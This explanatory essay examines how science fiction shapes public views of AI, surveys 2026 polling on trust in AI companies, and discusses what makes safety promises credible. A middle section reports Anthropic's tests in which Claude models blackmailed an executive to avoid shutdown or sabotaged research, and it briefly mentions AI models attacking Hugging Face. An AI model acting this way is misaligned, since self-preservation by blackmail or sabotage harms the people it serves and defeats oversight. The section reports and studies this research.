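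These students described bad futures in more detail than good ones, but the cause of the gap is unclear. People might find bad futures easier to describe even without films about robots, because a disaster has events in it, while a good life is partly an absence of trouble. One student similarly said that a negative vision has more potential for drama than one where everyone is happy. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions about a technology that film-makers have mostly ignored, such as batteries. If people still gave more detail about the bad future, films would explain less of the gap.

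How often people bring up fiction also depends heavily on the question. When Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, asked people in Britain how they would describe AI to a friend, only 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned fiction. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans for the first thing that came to mind about AI, and 203 of 1,936, about one in ten, named a work of science fiction or a character from one. The students in Budapest talked for up to an hour about robots and the distant future, which gave them far more opportunities to mention fiction. That 50 of the 60 did so shows that films come to mind easily in that kind of conversation, but not that people think of them whenever they use ChatGPT.

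### Before and after ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, many students had never used an advanced AI system, and several had tried only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. Films were therefore often their main source of ideas about AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. In 2021 and 2022, students had often assumed that AI wouldn't be able to produce real art for the foreseeable future. By 2024 that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already moving into artists' work.

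Some students thought the films were more believable because chatbots already talk fluently, while others thought that using a chatbot showed how much the films exaggerate. Using AI didn't close the imagination gap. Students in the second round drew more on their own experience to describe a good future, but this future was often similar to the present.

These comparisons are rough, because the two rounds appear to involve different students and Vicsek and Pinter don't report how many in each round mentioned films. The second group had also lived through two years of news about ChatGPT, so the news, rather than their own use of it, may have changed their answers. The last interviews took place well over a year before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether the attack led people to draw on films again when they think about AI.

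Vicsek and Pinter caution against generalizing from their results, because sixty students in one capital city can't represent Hungary, let alone people elsewhere. Young, educated people may fear AI less than others do, and they have probably seen more dystopian stories than older people have.

Their remedy is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They want several competing visions, and they warn that such exercises must not help technology companies present their own plans as everyone's. The warning is sensible because the companies have more money than anybody else to spend on portraying a happy future with AI.

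Researchers disagree about which AI stories are missing. Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious utopias, and contrast this with the work of Chubb and others, who interviewed experts and put more emphasis on realistic stories. Participants in that study, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, complained that popular culture had polarised views of AI, and that vivid stories about superintelligence can distract people from more pressing problems. One said that such stories are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they are "where the greatest risk lies".

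### What people think is likely

Most of the 60 students in Budapest believed that science fiction films exaggerate something real. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two thought it highly realistic. The rest mostly agreed with the student who saw "a little bit of truth" in such films, terribly amplified. They generally put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away and thought moderately good futures, with robots that help around the house, were more achievable.

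The students expected a different future from the one they could describe best. A few decided that the films' relentless gloom must be wrong and became more hopeful about AI. Vicsek and Pinter see a danger in this scepticism, because people may dismiss a real problem that sounds like a film. Commentators did something similar in September 2026 when they treated warnings about AI as warnings about Skynet.

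Research on other subjects supports the idea that people can use a story without believing it. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* cites Michael and Carter's study of students' understanding of genetics, which found that students treated magazines, fiction and textbooks alike with some scepticism, and "found facts in fictions and fictions in facts". *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes a participant in a discussion of AI in healthcare who said they had probably first met the idea in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, and had taken it for "a fantasy world".

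In the much larger British survey, Cave and colleagues questioned 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to match the UK population. Those who had heard of AI saw eight claims about what it might do, four hopes and four fears. They said which claims they had come across in the media or in conversation, then rated each claim on ten-point scales. In the table, "concerned" and "unlikely" mean a score of 1 to 3, and "likely" means a score of 8 to 10.

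| Claim about AI | Had heard it | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| It provides smarter weapons and strengthens the military | 30% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| People rely on it too much, and it replaces them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
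| It transforms medicine so that people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| It becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| People prefer its company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| It enhances people's bodies until they are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

The first and third columns of figures suggest that people did not simply believe the stories they had heard most often. Fewer people had heard about smarter weapons than about computers becoming more powerful than humans, but more thought the weapons were likely. People's fears also differed from their expectations. Half of the respondents were concerned that people might come to prefer AI's company, although only 18% thought it likely.

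Cave and colleagues didn't ask people what they watched, so their survey can't show how films affected expectations of AI. The claim closest to *The Terminator* was that computers will become more powerful than people, which someone could believe without expecting computers to kill anyone. One result hints at an influence from fiction, since a quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues think this is partly because films so often give AI a body, and partly because AI and robotics research overlap.

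Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, used focus groups and an online US survey with 1,222 responses to ask directly about fiction. They found that Americans' knowledge of AI was patchy, and that people's beliefs about AI in films and television had a statistically significant relationship with their beliefs about real AI.

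This is a correlation, and the influence could run in either direction. A film might persuade someone that AI is dangerous, but a person who already thinks so is also more likely to find the film realistic. Statistical significance also doesn't measure how strong the relationship is. With 1,222 responses, even a correlation of about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, would pass the usual test. According to the project description that accompanies the data, by Baker, Scott and Toprac (2021), the team was studying "how media representations shape public perceptions of AI". The word "shape" implies an influence that a survey taken at one moment can't demonstrate.

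Experiments are better at showing cause. Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some people a full-length film with a humanlike robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanlike robots afterwards, and people with a clearer understanding also associated such robots more strongly with themselves. Appel argues that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting. A single film can therefore change how people think about robots, at least for a while, without necessarily making them more afraid.

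### What people want governments to do

Brewer and colleagues came closer than most researchers to testing whether science fiction changes people's policy views. They surveyed their 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Both times they measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, combining people's views on whether developers should build it, whether the government should fund research on it, and whether to ban it.

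Watching science fiction made no clear difference to how people's views changed over those six months. Each step up in how often they watched it went with a change of 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate was precise enough to make a large overall effect in that period unlikely. Following technology news had a clearer effect of 0.10 points per step, or about a third of a point between people who hardly ever followed it and those who followed it nearly every day.

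When asked what first came to mind, frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to name a film or character. The odds rose by about a third with each step up in viewing, which the article misprints as a tenfold increase. But frequent viewers were no more likely to describe AI as a catastrophe or out of control. People who did describe it that way scored 0.26 points lower on support for AI than others, whereas people who named a work of fiction scored about the same as everyone else. This is the best evidence that films give people something to say about AI without making them more hostile to it. However, many answers were only a word or two long, so it is hard to know what people meant by "Terminator".

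Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits, but the direction depended on the habit. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were more supportive of AI than people who didn't watch it, scoring 2.89 points against 2.30. But among the fans, those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues scored 1.77, while those who never did scored 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, made science fiction's hostile machines seem far-fetched, while conversations tended to focus on the more dramatic films. The three combinations they tested explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's views, and the researchers warn against overstating these effects.

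Asking the same people twice is better than asking them once, but the results are still correlations, and they cover only six months. Someone who watched *The Terminator* as a teenager in 1984 may have formed her opinion of AI then, and the study would count her as unchanged. Brewer and colleagues asked how often people watched science fiction, not which titles, so the effect of friendly androids like those in *Star Trek* may have offset the effect of killer ones.

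Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation in an experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they describe in a summary for Good Authority of their 2018 article. They checked whether people became more opposed to the weapons when the questions called them "killer robots". They also asked which hit films and series people had seen. Half the sample got these questions before the ones about weapons and the other half got them after, so that only the first half had films in mind when they answered the questions about weapons.

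Neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. But people who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the questions about films first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but found it only among the most devoted fans.

Only part of that result is experimental. Young and Carpenter controlled the wording and order of the questions, but not who had watched dozens of science fiction films. Fans may differ from other people in many ways that affect their views on weapons. Fans' stronger reaction after the reminder is better evidence that films played some part, though it comes from a small share of the sample.

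An earlier survey by the university, UMass (2013), described the campaign either as "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" or by its name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Fifty-three percent supported the campaign, 19% opposed it and 28% weren't sure, and the wording had no significant effect. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

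Vicsek and Pinter cite Kitzinger (2010) on what she calls the "sci-fi alibi", the habit of dismissing public worries about a technology as something people got from films. An AI company could use the same alibi, blaming public distrust on *The Terminator* without asking whether people distrust it because it dropped a promise.

Other experiments suggest that the surrounding message matters as much as the fiction. Brewer and colleagues describe one by Bingaman and others, in which support for AI was lowest among people who saw a text about its dangers with pictures of menacing machines such as Skynet, and highest among those who saw a text about progress with pictures of friendly robots. Obozintsev tested similar messages in a University of Delaware thesis and found that they hardly affected opinions, though a positive message that also addressed people's fears produced more positive feelings.

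Fiction may also affect what people think is acceptable in politics. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The researchers found no evidence that the stories reduced trust in politics. They studied dystopias in general, not AI, so a film about robots may not have the same effect. If it does, surveys of trust in AI companies might miss it.

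### Beyond Britain and America

Most of these studies cover a single country, usually a Western one. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, compared stories about military AI in France, India, Japan and the United States. They noted that researchers know relatively little about whether such stories influence what different publics think.

The Budapest interviews extend the research to Hungary, but they aren't much of a cross-cultural test, because Hollywood dominates science fiction there too and none of the students mentioned a Hungarian story. A better test would compare people who grew up with different fictional machines. This might be possible, since Vicsek and Pinter cite research that found Western influence around the world but clearer local differences in some Asian countries.

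Some scholars think fiction has a much stronger effect than these results suggest. Vicsek and Pinter list a 2025 systematic review by Bo, Marof and Zaremohzzabieh, on negative stereotypes in science fiction and fantasy, among the works that take this view. A review can show that many studies have similar results, but if those studies are correlational, combining them won't show whether films make people fearful or people who are already fearful find films convincing.

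### Do hostile machines in stories teach real ones?

Anthropic believes that its own models misbehaved partly because the text it trained them on includes so many stories about hostile machines.

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models had a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known one. Claude Opus 4 was monitoring email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge, where an executive was about to shut it down. The model discovered from his inbox that he was having an affair and tried to blackmail him. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, Anthropic later said that its earlier models had done this in up to 96% of tests, which is the highest rate rather than a typical one. Models from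 other companies behaved similarly.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), by a team at Anthropic, considered three explanations for a model's use of blackmail in a test: the company's training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged it, some other part of the training had, or the safety training had a gap. The paper concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test the model was acting on its own and using tools such as email.

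Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that a model tested in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. They suggest that it treats the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. They write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories".

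In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training was partly tied to a character called Claude, and that when the model played a different character, it drew on other ideas of how an AI behaves.

The researchers also tried changing those ideas. They had a model write clearly fictional stories about AIs that behave well by the standards of the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, then trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, yet the trained model misbehaved significantly less in the tests. Training on a larger collection, which added documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

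The team tried several other kinds of training as well:

| What the training added | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar tests | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | Average of three tests | 22% | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |
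| Conversations in which an AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with many positive stories | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The last row uses a different measure, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. But the conversations giving advice worked very well without any stories, so fiction wasn't the only way to fix the problem, whatever its cause. They also needed only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of examples.

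These results are good evidence that stories in a model's training can change what it does in situations the stories never mention. They are much weaker evidence that hostile stories caused the blackmail. New stories might reduce the behavior even if earlier stories did not cause it. The improvement might also come from the careful ethical reasoning in the new stories rather than from displacing hostile portrayals of AI such as Skynet. The comparison model in the 14-million-token experiment had no story stage, so a third model trained on the same amount of fiction with no AI in it would help to show what made the difference.

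Researchers could test the claim directly by training two models on the same text, but removing stories about hostile machines from one model's copy. This would be expensive, and they would have to decide what counts as a story. News reports, forum arguments and scientific papers also describe AIs that lie and resist shutdown. So do Anthropic's accounts of its blackmail tests, but they can't explain Claude Sonnet 4's results, because that model finished pretraining before Anthropic published the accounts.

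### The reaction when Anthropic blamed fiction

Anthropic's public summary was broader than the team's hypothesis. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes a post on X in which the company said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The post did not specifically mention fiction, and someone who read only that sentence would not learn that Anthropic's safety training had a gap.

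Headline writers simplified the claim further. The Next Web stated as fact that Claude had learned to blackmail by reading stories. Slashdot, summarizing a TechCrunch report, held evil portrayals of AI "responsible" in its headline. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) was more careful, attributing the claim to Anthropic in both the headline and the article.

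Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had treated science fiction as a proven cause and overstated the significance of the 96% figure. The corrected text adds that later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test, and that a score of zero doesn't prove a model could never blackmail anyone in another setting. It concludes that the research gives no factual basis for blaming novelists.

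Futurism's openly hostile *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming "the internet at large", and in effect humanity, for what its own product had done. It also repeated the suspicion that AI companies describe frightening problems to sell the solutions.

Futurism's first complaint is partly fair. Novelists didn't ask anyone to train a chatbot on their books. Anthropic chose the training text, so it is responsible for the result even if the hypothesis about fiction is correct, just as Microsoft was responsible for Tay.

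But the complaint fits the post on X much better than the research. Kutasov and colleagues put most of the responsibility on Anthropic's own safety training and describe what the company changed. People who saw only the headlines learned about the film villains but missed the company's admission about its own work.

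## How much the public trusts AI companies

In polls throughout 2026, from about six in ten to three in four Americans said they didn't trust AI companies or the people who run them. Much of that range probably comes from differences in what the pollsters asked.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, found the smallest majority. It surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, and about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* gives the figure as 59%.

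By September, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over the four days to 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg).

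In a later survey, conducted between 16 and 23 November, Pew asked 1,754 adults how much confidence they had in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interest. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that 4% had a great deal, 29% a fair amount, 45% little and 22% none. Three-quarters of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military, 52% in journalists and 38% in business leaders. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) ranks tech leaders below the other groups, but at 33% they are effectively tied for last place with elected officials, at 32%.

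Pew asked about the whole technology industry, so some people may have been thinking of social media companies, which Verasight's respondents judged more harshly than AI companies.

### What the pollsters asked about

Other polls measured trust in AI itself (YouGov, 2026) or in ordinary businesses to use it responsibly (Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how often people thought they could trust the information AI generates, and TechSpot reported the result.

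| What people judged | Question | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI tells them | How much of the time they can "trust the information generated by AI" | Quinnipiac, March, 1,397 adults | 76% only some of the time or hardly ever |
| AI | How much they trust it | Economist/YouGov, 13–16 February | 58% not much or not at all |
| Businesses that use AI | Whether they trust businesses to use it responsibly | Bentley-Gallup, 2026 | 27% a lot or some |
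| US companies that develop and use AI | How confident they are that the companies will do so responsibly | Pew, 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | 59% little or no confidence |
| AI companies' precautions | Whether they worry that the companies haven't gone far enough to prevent serious harm | Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | 73% worry |
| AI companies' leaders | Whether they trust them | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | 74% do not |
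| Technology companies' leaders | How much confidence they have in them to act in the public's best interest | Pew, 16–23 November, 1,754 adults | 67% little or none |
| Named chatbots | Whether they use them | Pew, 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | ChatGPT 44%, Gemini 24%, Claude 6% |

In August, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) concluded that people trust the makers of AI even less than AI itself. Only some comparisons in the table support this. Distrust of AI companies' leaders (74%) is well above distrust of AI (58%), but about the same as the share who rarely trust what AI tells them (76%). Distrust of the companies (59%) is about the same as distrust of AI. A pollster could settle this by asking random halves of one sample the same question with only the noun changed, as Young and Carpenter did with "killer robots".

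People can also worry about an institution they trust, as a mother might trust her son's school but worry that it hasn't done enough about bullying. Some of the 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll may therefore think reasonably well of AI companies.

Even questions about the same people can get different answers. On 13 November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans to rate "the leaders of major AI companies". Someone who considers an executive honest but expects him to put shareholders first might tell YouGov that he is fairly trustworthy, yet give an unfavourable answer to Pew, which asked about the public's best interest.

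Pew measured use of named AI products, but not trust in them. Verasight's question about Anthropic came closer to measuring trust, but most people had no opinion. Answers about AI also vary with the task. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims.

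### Why an average would mislead

The four results about AI or technology companies and their leaders (59%, 73%, 74% and 67%) average about 68%, but this average has no clear meaning because it combines measures of confidence, worry and trust, and combines views of companies with views of their leaders.

The available answers matter as much as the subject. Four polls asked whether AI is good or bad for society, including one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes:

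| Poll | Bad | Good | Both equally, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| Bentley-Gallup, 2026 | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Pew, February 2026 (over the next 20 years) | 40% | 16% | 44% |

Ipsos carried out the first two polls within about a month of each other. In the ABC poll, 57% of respondents were against AI, compared with 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Among respondents with a clear view, however, only 58% were negative in the ABC poll, compared with 78% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The ABC poll seems to have pushed undecided people to choose a side, and many of them chose "good".

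In Pew surveys, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026. A separate Pew survey in spring 2025, cited by Stanford HAI, found that 47% distrusted the government's ability to do so. That survey was part of an international series and asked about trust rather than confidence, so its lower figure is not evidence that confidence recovered in 2025 and then collapsed.

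### Has trust fallen?

The few surveys that repeat a question show less change than the headlines suggest. Gallup and Bentley University found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Gallup calls this "not a large decline", and trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

In its annual survey of about 30 countries, Ipsos asked whether people trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. Stanford HAI puts the share who do at 50% for 2023, 47% for 2024 and 48% for 2025, so trust hardly changed before the events of 2026.

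Americans became more negative about AI between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. By late September the figure was 53%, which suggests that the Hugging Face attack did not turn many more people against AI.

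On other measures the changes are small or contradictory. The share of adults who said the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more concerned than excited was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest since the series began in March, but a three-point change between two polls of this size could easily be due to chance.

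Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) found that the share of people who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% in September to 46% between 1 and 5 October, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51% to 45%. The White House accord, which the companies signed on 29 September, may not explain the change, because Navigator found that people were hearing both good and bad news about AI. Navigator also asked about the technology, not the companies.

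None of these series follows trust in AI developers through the events of 2026. The September polls found widespread distrust, but they don't show how much of it was new.

### More use, little trust

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. The share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February, up from 33% in 2024, but the increase is approximate because Pew changed its question between the two surveys.

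Many people surely use products from AI companies they distrust, but Pew's totals don't show how many. In those totals, 49% of adults use chatbots and 59% have little or no confidence in the companies, so at least 8% must be in both groups. The overlap is probably much larger, but Pew would need to publish users' answers separately to show it.

There is much stronger evidence that people use AI without fully trusting what it tells them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, about 73% had used AI and 76% trusted its information only some of the time or hardly ever, so at least two-thirds of those who had used it had these doubts. This may be sensible, since chatbots make mistakes but can still be useful.

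Convenience explains part of the gap. In Pew's survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly three in five users find them helpful for productivity. The most common use was searching for information, and many people used chatbots for fun. A bad answer does little harm to someone who asks ChatGPT for a pasta recipe, so she has little reason to look into OpenAI's safety record first.

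Some people who distrust AI companies may have no easy alternative to using their products. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, where a manager may expect it. Switching chatbots won't help much if they distrust the whole industry. Still, half of adults don't use chatbots at all, and The Next Web reports that 60% of those people say it is because they aren't interested. The pollsters did not report asking users whether they felt they had a choice.

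People may also trust a tool without trusting its maker. An airline passenger can trust the plane to land safely while expecting the company to overcharge her for baggage. This probably describes some satisfied ChatGPT users, but it can't be the whole explanation, because so many people doubt the tool too.

The polls best fit the explanation that people expect AI to be better for them than for everyone else. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. Pew similarly found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves.

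### Age, party, country and expertise

Young adults use AI the most but trust it and the businesses behind it the least. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% to 28%). Yet Gallup found that among people aged 18 to 29, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The exact changes are uncertain because the sample for one age group is small, but other pollsters found the same pattern. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) also reports rising concern among young adults.

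In these results, the age group that knows AI best has become less trusting. That makes it hard to blame distrust on unfamiliarity, or to expect that people will warm to AI once they have tried it, as companies sometimes hope.

Republicans are somewhat more trusting than Democrats. In Gallup's survey, they trusted businesses' use of AI more than any other political group did, although the share who trusted it fell from 41% to 35%. In the ABC poll, 47% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats said AI was bad for society. An Associated Press-NORC poll found that about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

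Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the US government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024. The obvious explanation is that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. A drop in a party's trust may therefore reflect who is president more than anything an AI company did.

International comparisons say more about governments than about AI companies. In spring 2025, Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI reports these results, among others:

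| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| India | 65% |
| Average of all countries | 54% |
| Germany | 49% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

Americans ranked last in trusting their government to regulate AI. The exact American figure is uncertain, because Pew's international survey that spring found that 44% of Americans trusted the government to regulate AI effectively. A company can't easily reassure people who trust neither it nor the government by saying that officials approve of its plans.

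British people don't seem much fonder of AI companies than Americans are. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five were not fans of the big AI companies.

Use of AI and trust in it are more closely linked across countries than over time in the United States. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, and trust in it was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly and 40% to 48% trusted it. Online surveys tend to reach younger, more urban and better-educated people in emerging economies, which may exaggerate these differences, but Stanford HAI notes that they remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

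AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. Fifty-six percent expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Seventy-three percent expected it to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Experts know more about AI, but many earn their living from it. Their optimism also isn't evidence that they trust AI companies, because a scientist who expects AI to cure diseases may still doubt that OpenAI will follow its own safety framework.

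### Worry about jobs

More Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than say they distrust AI companies. Gallup found that 79% thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Mint's *73% of young Americans fear AI will mean fewer jobs* reports that 71% in Pew's June survey expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

Job loss is a separate complaint from broken safety promises. A company could follow its safety framework perfectly and still sell software that puts thousands of people out of work, because the framework includes no commitment to protect jobs.

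Fear of job losses may lower trust in AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September, found that people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. It also found that views didn't closely follow age or party, so expectations about work may divide people more than either. But dislike of AI companies could instead lead people to expect job losses.

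Gallup's figures suggest that fear of job losses only partly explains changes in trust. Among adults under 30, the share expecting job losses rose by 13 points in the year when trust in businesses fell by 10 points, which is consistent with that explanation. Among all adults, though, both trust and the fear of job losses were higher in 2026 than in 2024. If that fear were the main influence on trust, trust should have fallen.

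Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, expressed both kinds of worry in an interview with the Associated Press. He brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it, but his biggest concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A pollster who recorded only that he was worried about AI would miss this difference, and an AI company's better plan for controlling rogue models would not address his main concern.

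### Whether broken promises lowered trust

CBS News found that people tended not to think AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own, and most wanted companies and the government to share the job. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% said companies weren't open enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

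Neither result shows that people think the companies have broken their word. People can like a company, believe it has kept its promises, and still want outside inspections.

The dates of the polls also do little to explain why people distrust AI companies. Pew's February survey ended on the 23rd, the day before Anthropic's new policy dropped its pledge to pause, so the 59% who lacked confidence in AI companies can't have been reacting to that decision. Quinnipiac's September poll came after the decision, but also after the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's warning and months of arguments about data centres. Any of these could have made people less trusting, and so could a general dislike of rich executives.

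It is also unclear how many people knew about the promises. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. But people may exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and a call for a slowdown is much easier to notice than a change in a safety framework. The reported results include no question about whether people had heard of any particular commitment or thought a company had kept it. People who have never heard of Anthropic's pledge to pause can't have lost trust because Anthropic dropped it, though they may have formed a general impression that AI companies don't keep their word.

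## What makes a safety promise believable

A careless company can publish the same safety promise as a careful one just as easily, so readers learn very little from it about which kind of company they are dealing with. Customers likewise learn little from a plumber who says he does good work. They learn much more if he also offers to fix any leak for free for five years, because that offer would ruin a plumber whose pipes often leak.

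The plumber's guarantee is a costly signal, an act that a careless company would lose too much by imitating. The careless company must stand to lose more than the careful one. A full-page newspaper advert about safety is expensive, but it costs both companies the same. If they let outsiders inspect their work, both lose some time and secrecy, but the careless one may also lose customers when the inspectors publish what they found.

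Without signals like this, companies get little credit for being careful. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper in favour of independent certification, argues that companies which invest heavily in safety can't reliably set their products apart from those of companies that merely claim to be responsible. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave very different scores to companies that had signed much the same White House pledges. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had also warned that developers may compete by cutting back on safety if nobody can check their claims.

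### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is careful, and then hears that it has made a safety pledge. Careful companies make such pledges 95% of the time, and careless ones 90% of the time. To update her belief, she takes the chance that a company is careful and makes the pledge, and divides it by the chance that a company of either kind makes the pledge. In symbols, P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given":

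P(careful | pledge) = P(pledge | careful) × P(careful) ÷ [P(pledge | careful) × P(careful) + P(pledge | careless) × P(careless)]

= (0.95 × 0.40) ÷ [(0.95 × 0.40) + (0.90 × 0.60)] = 0.38 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.41

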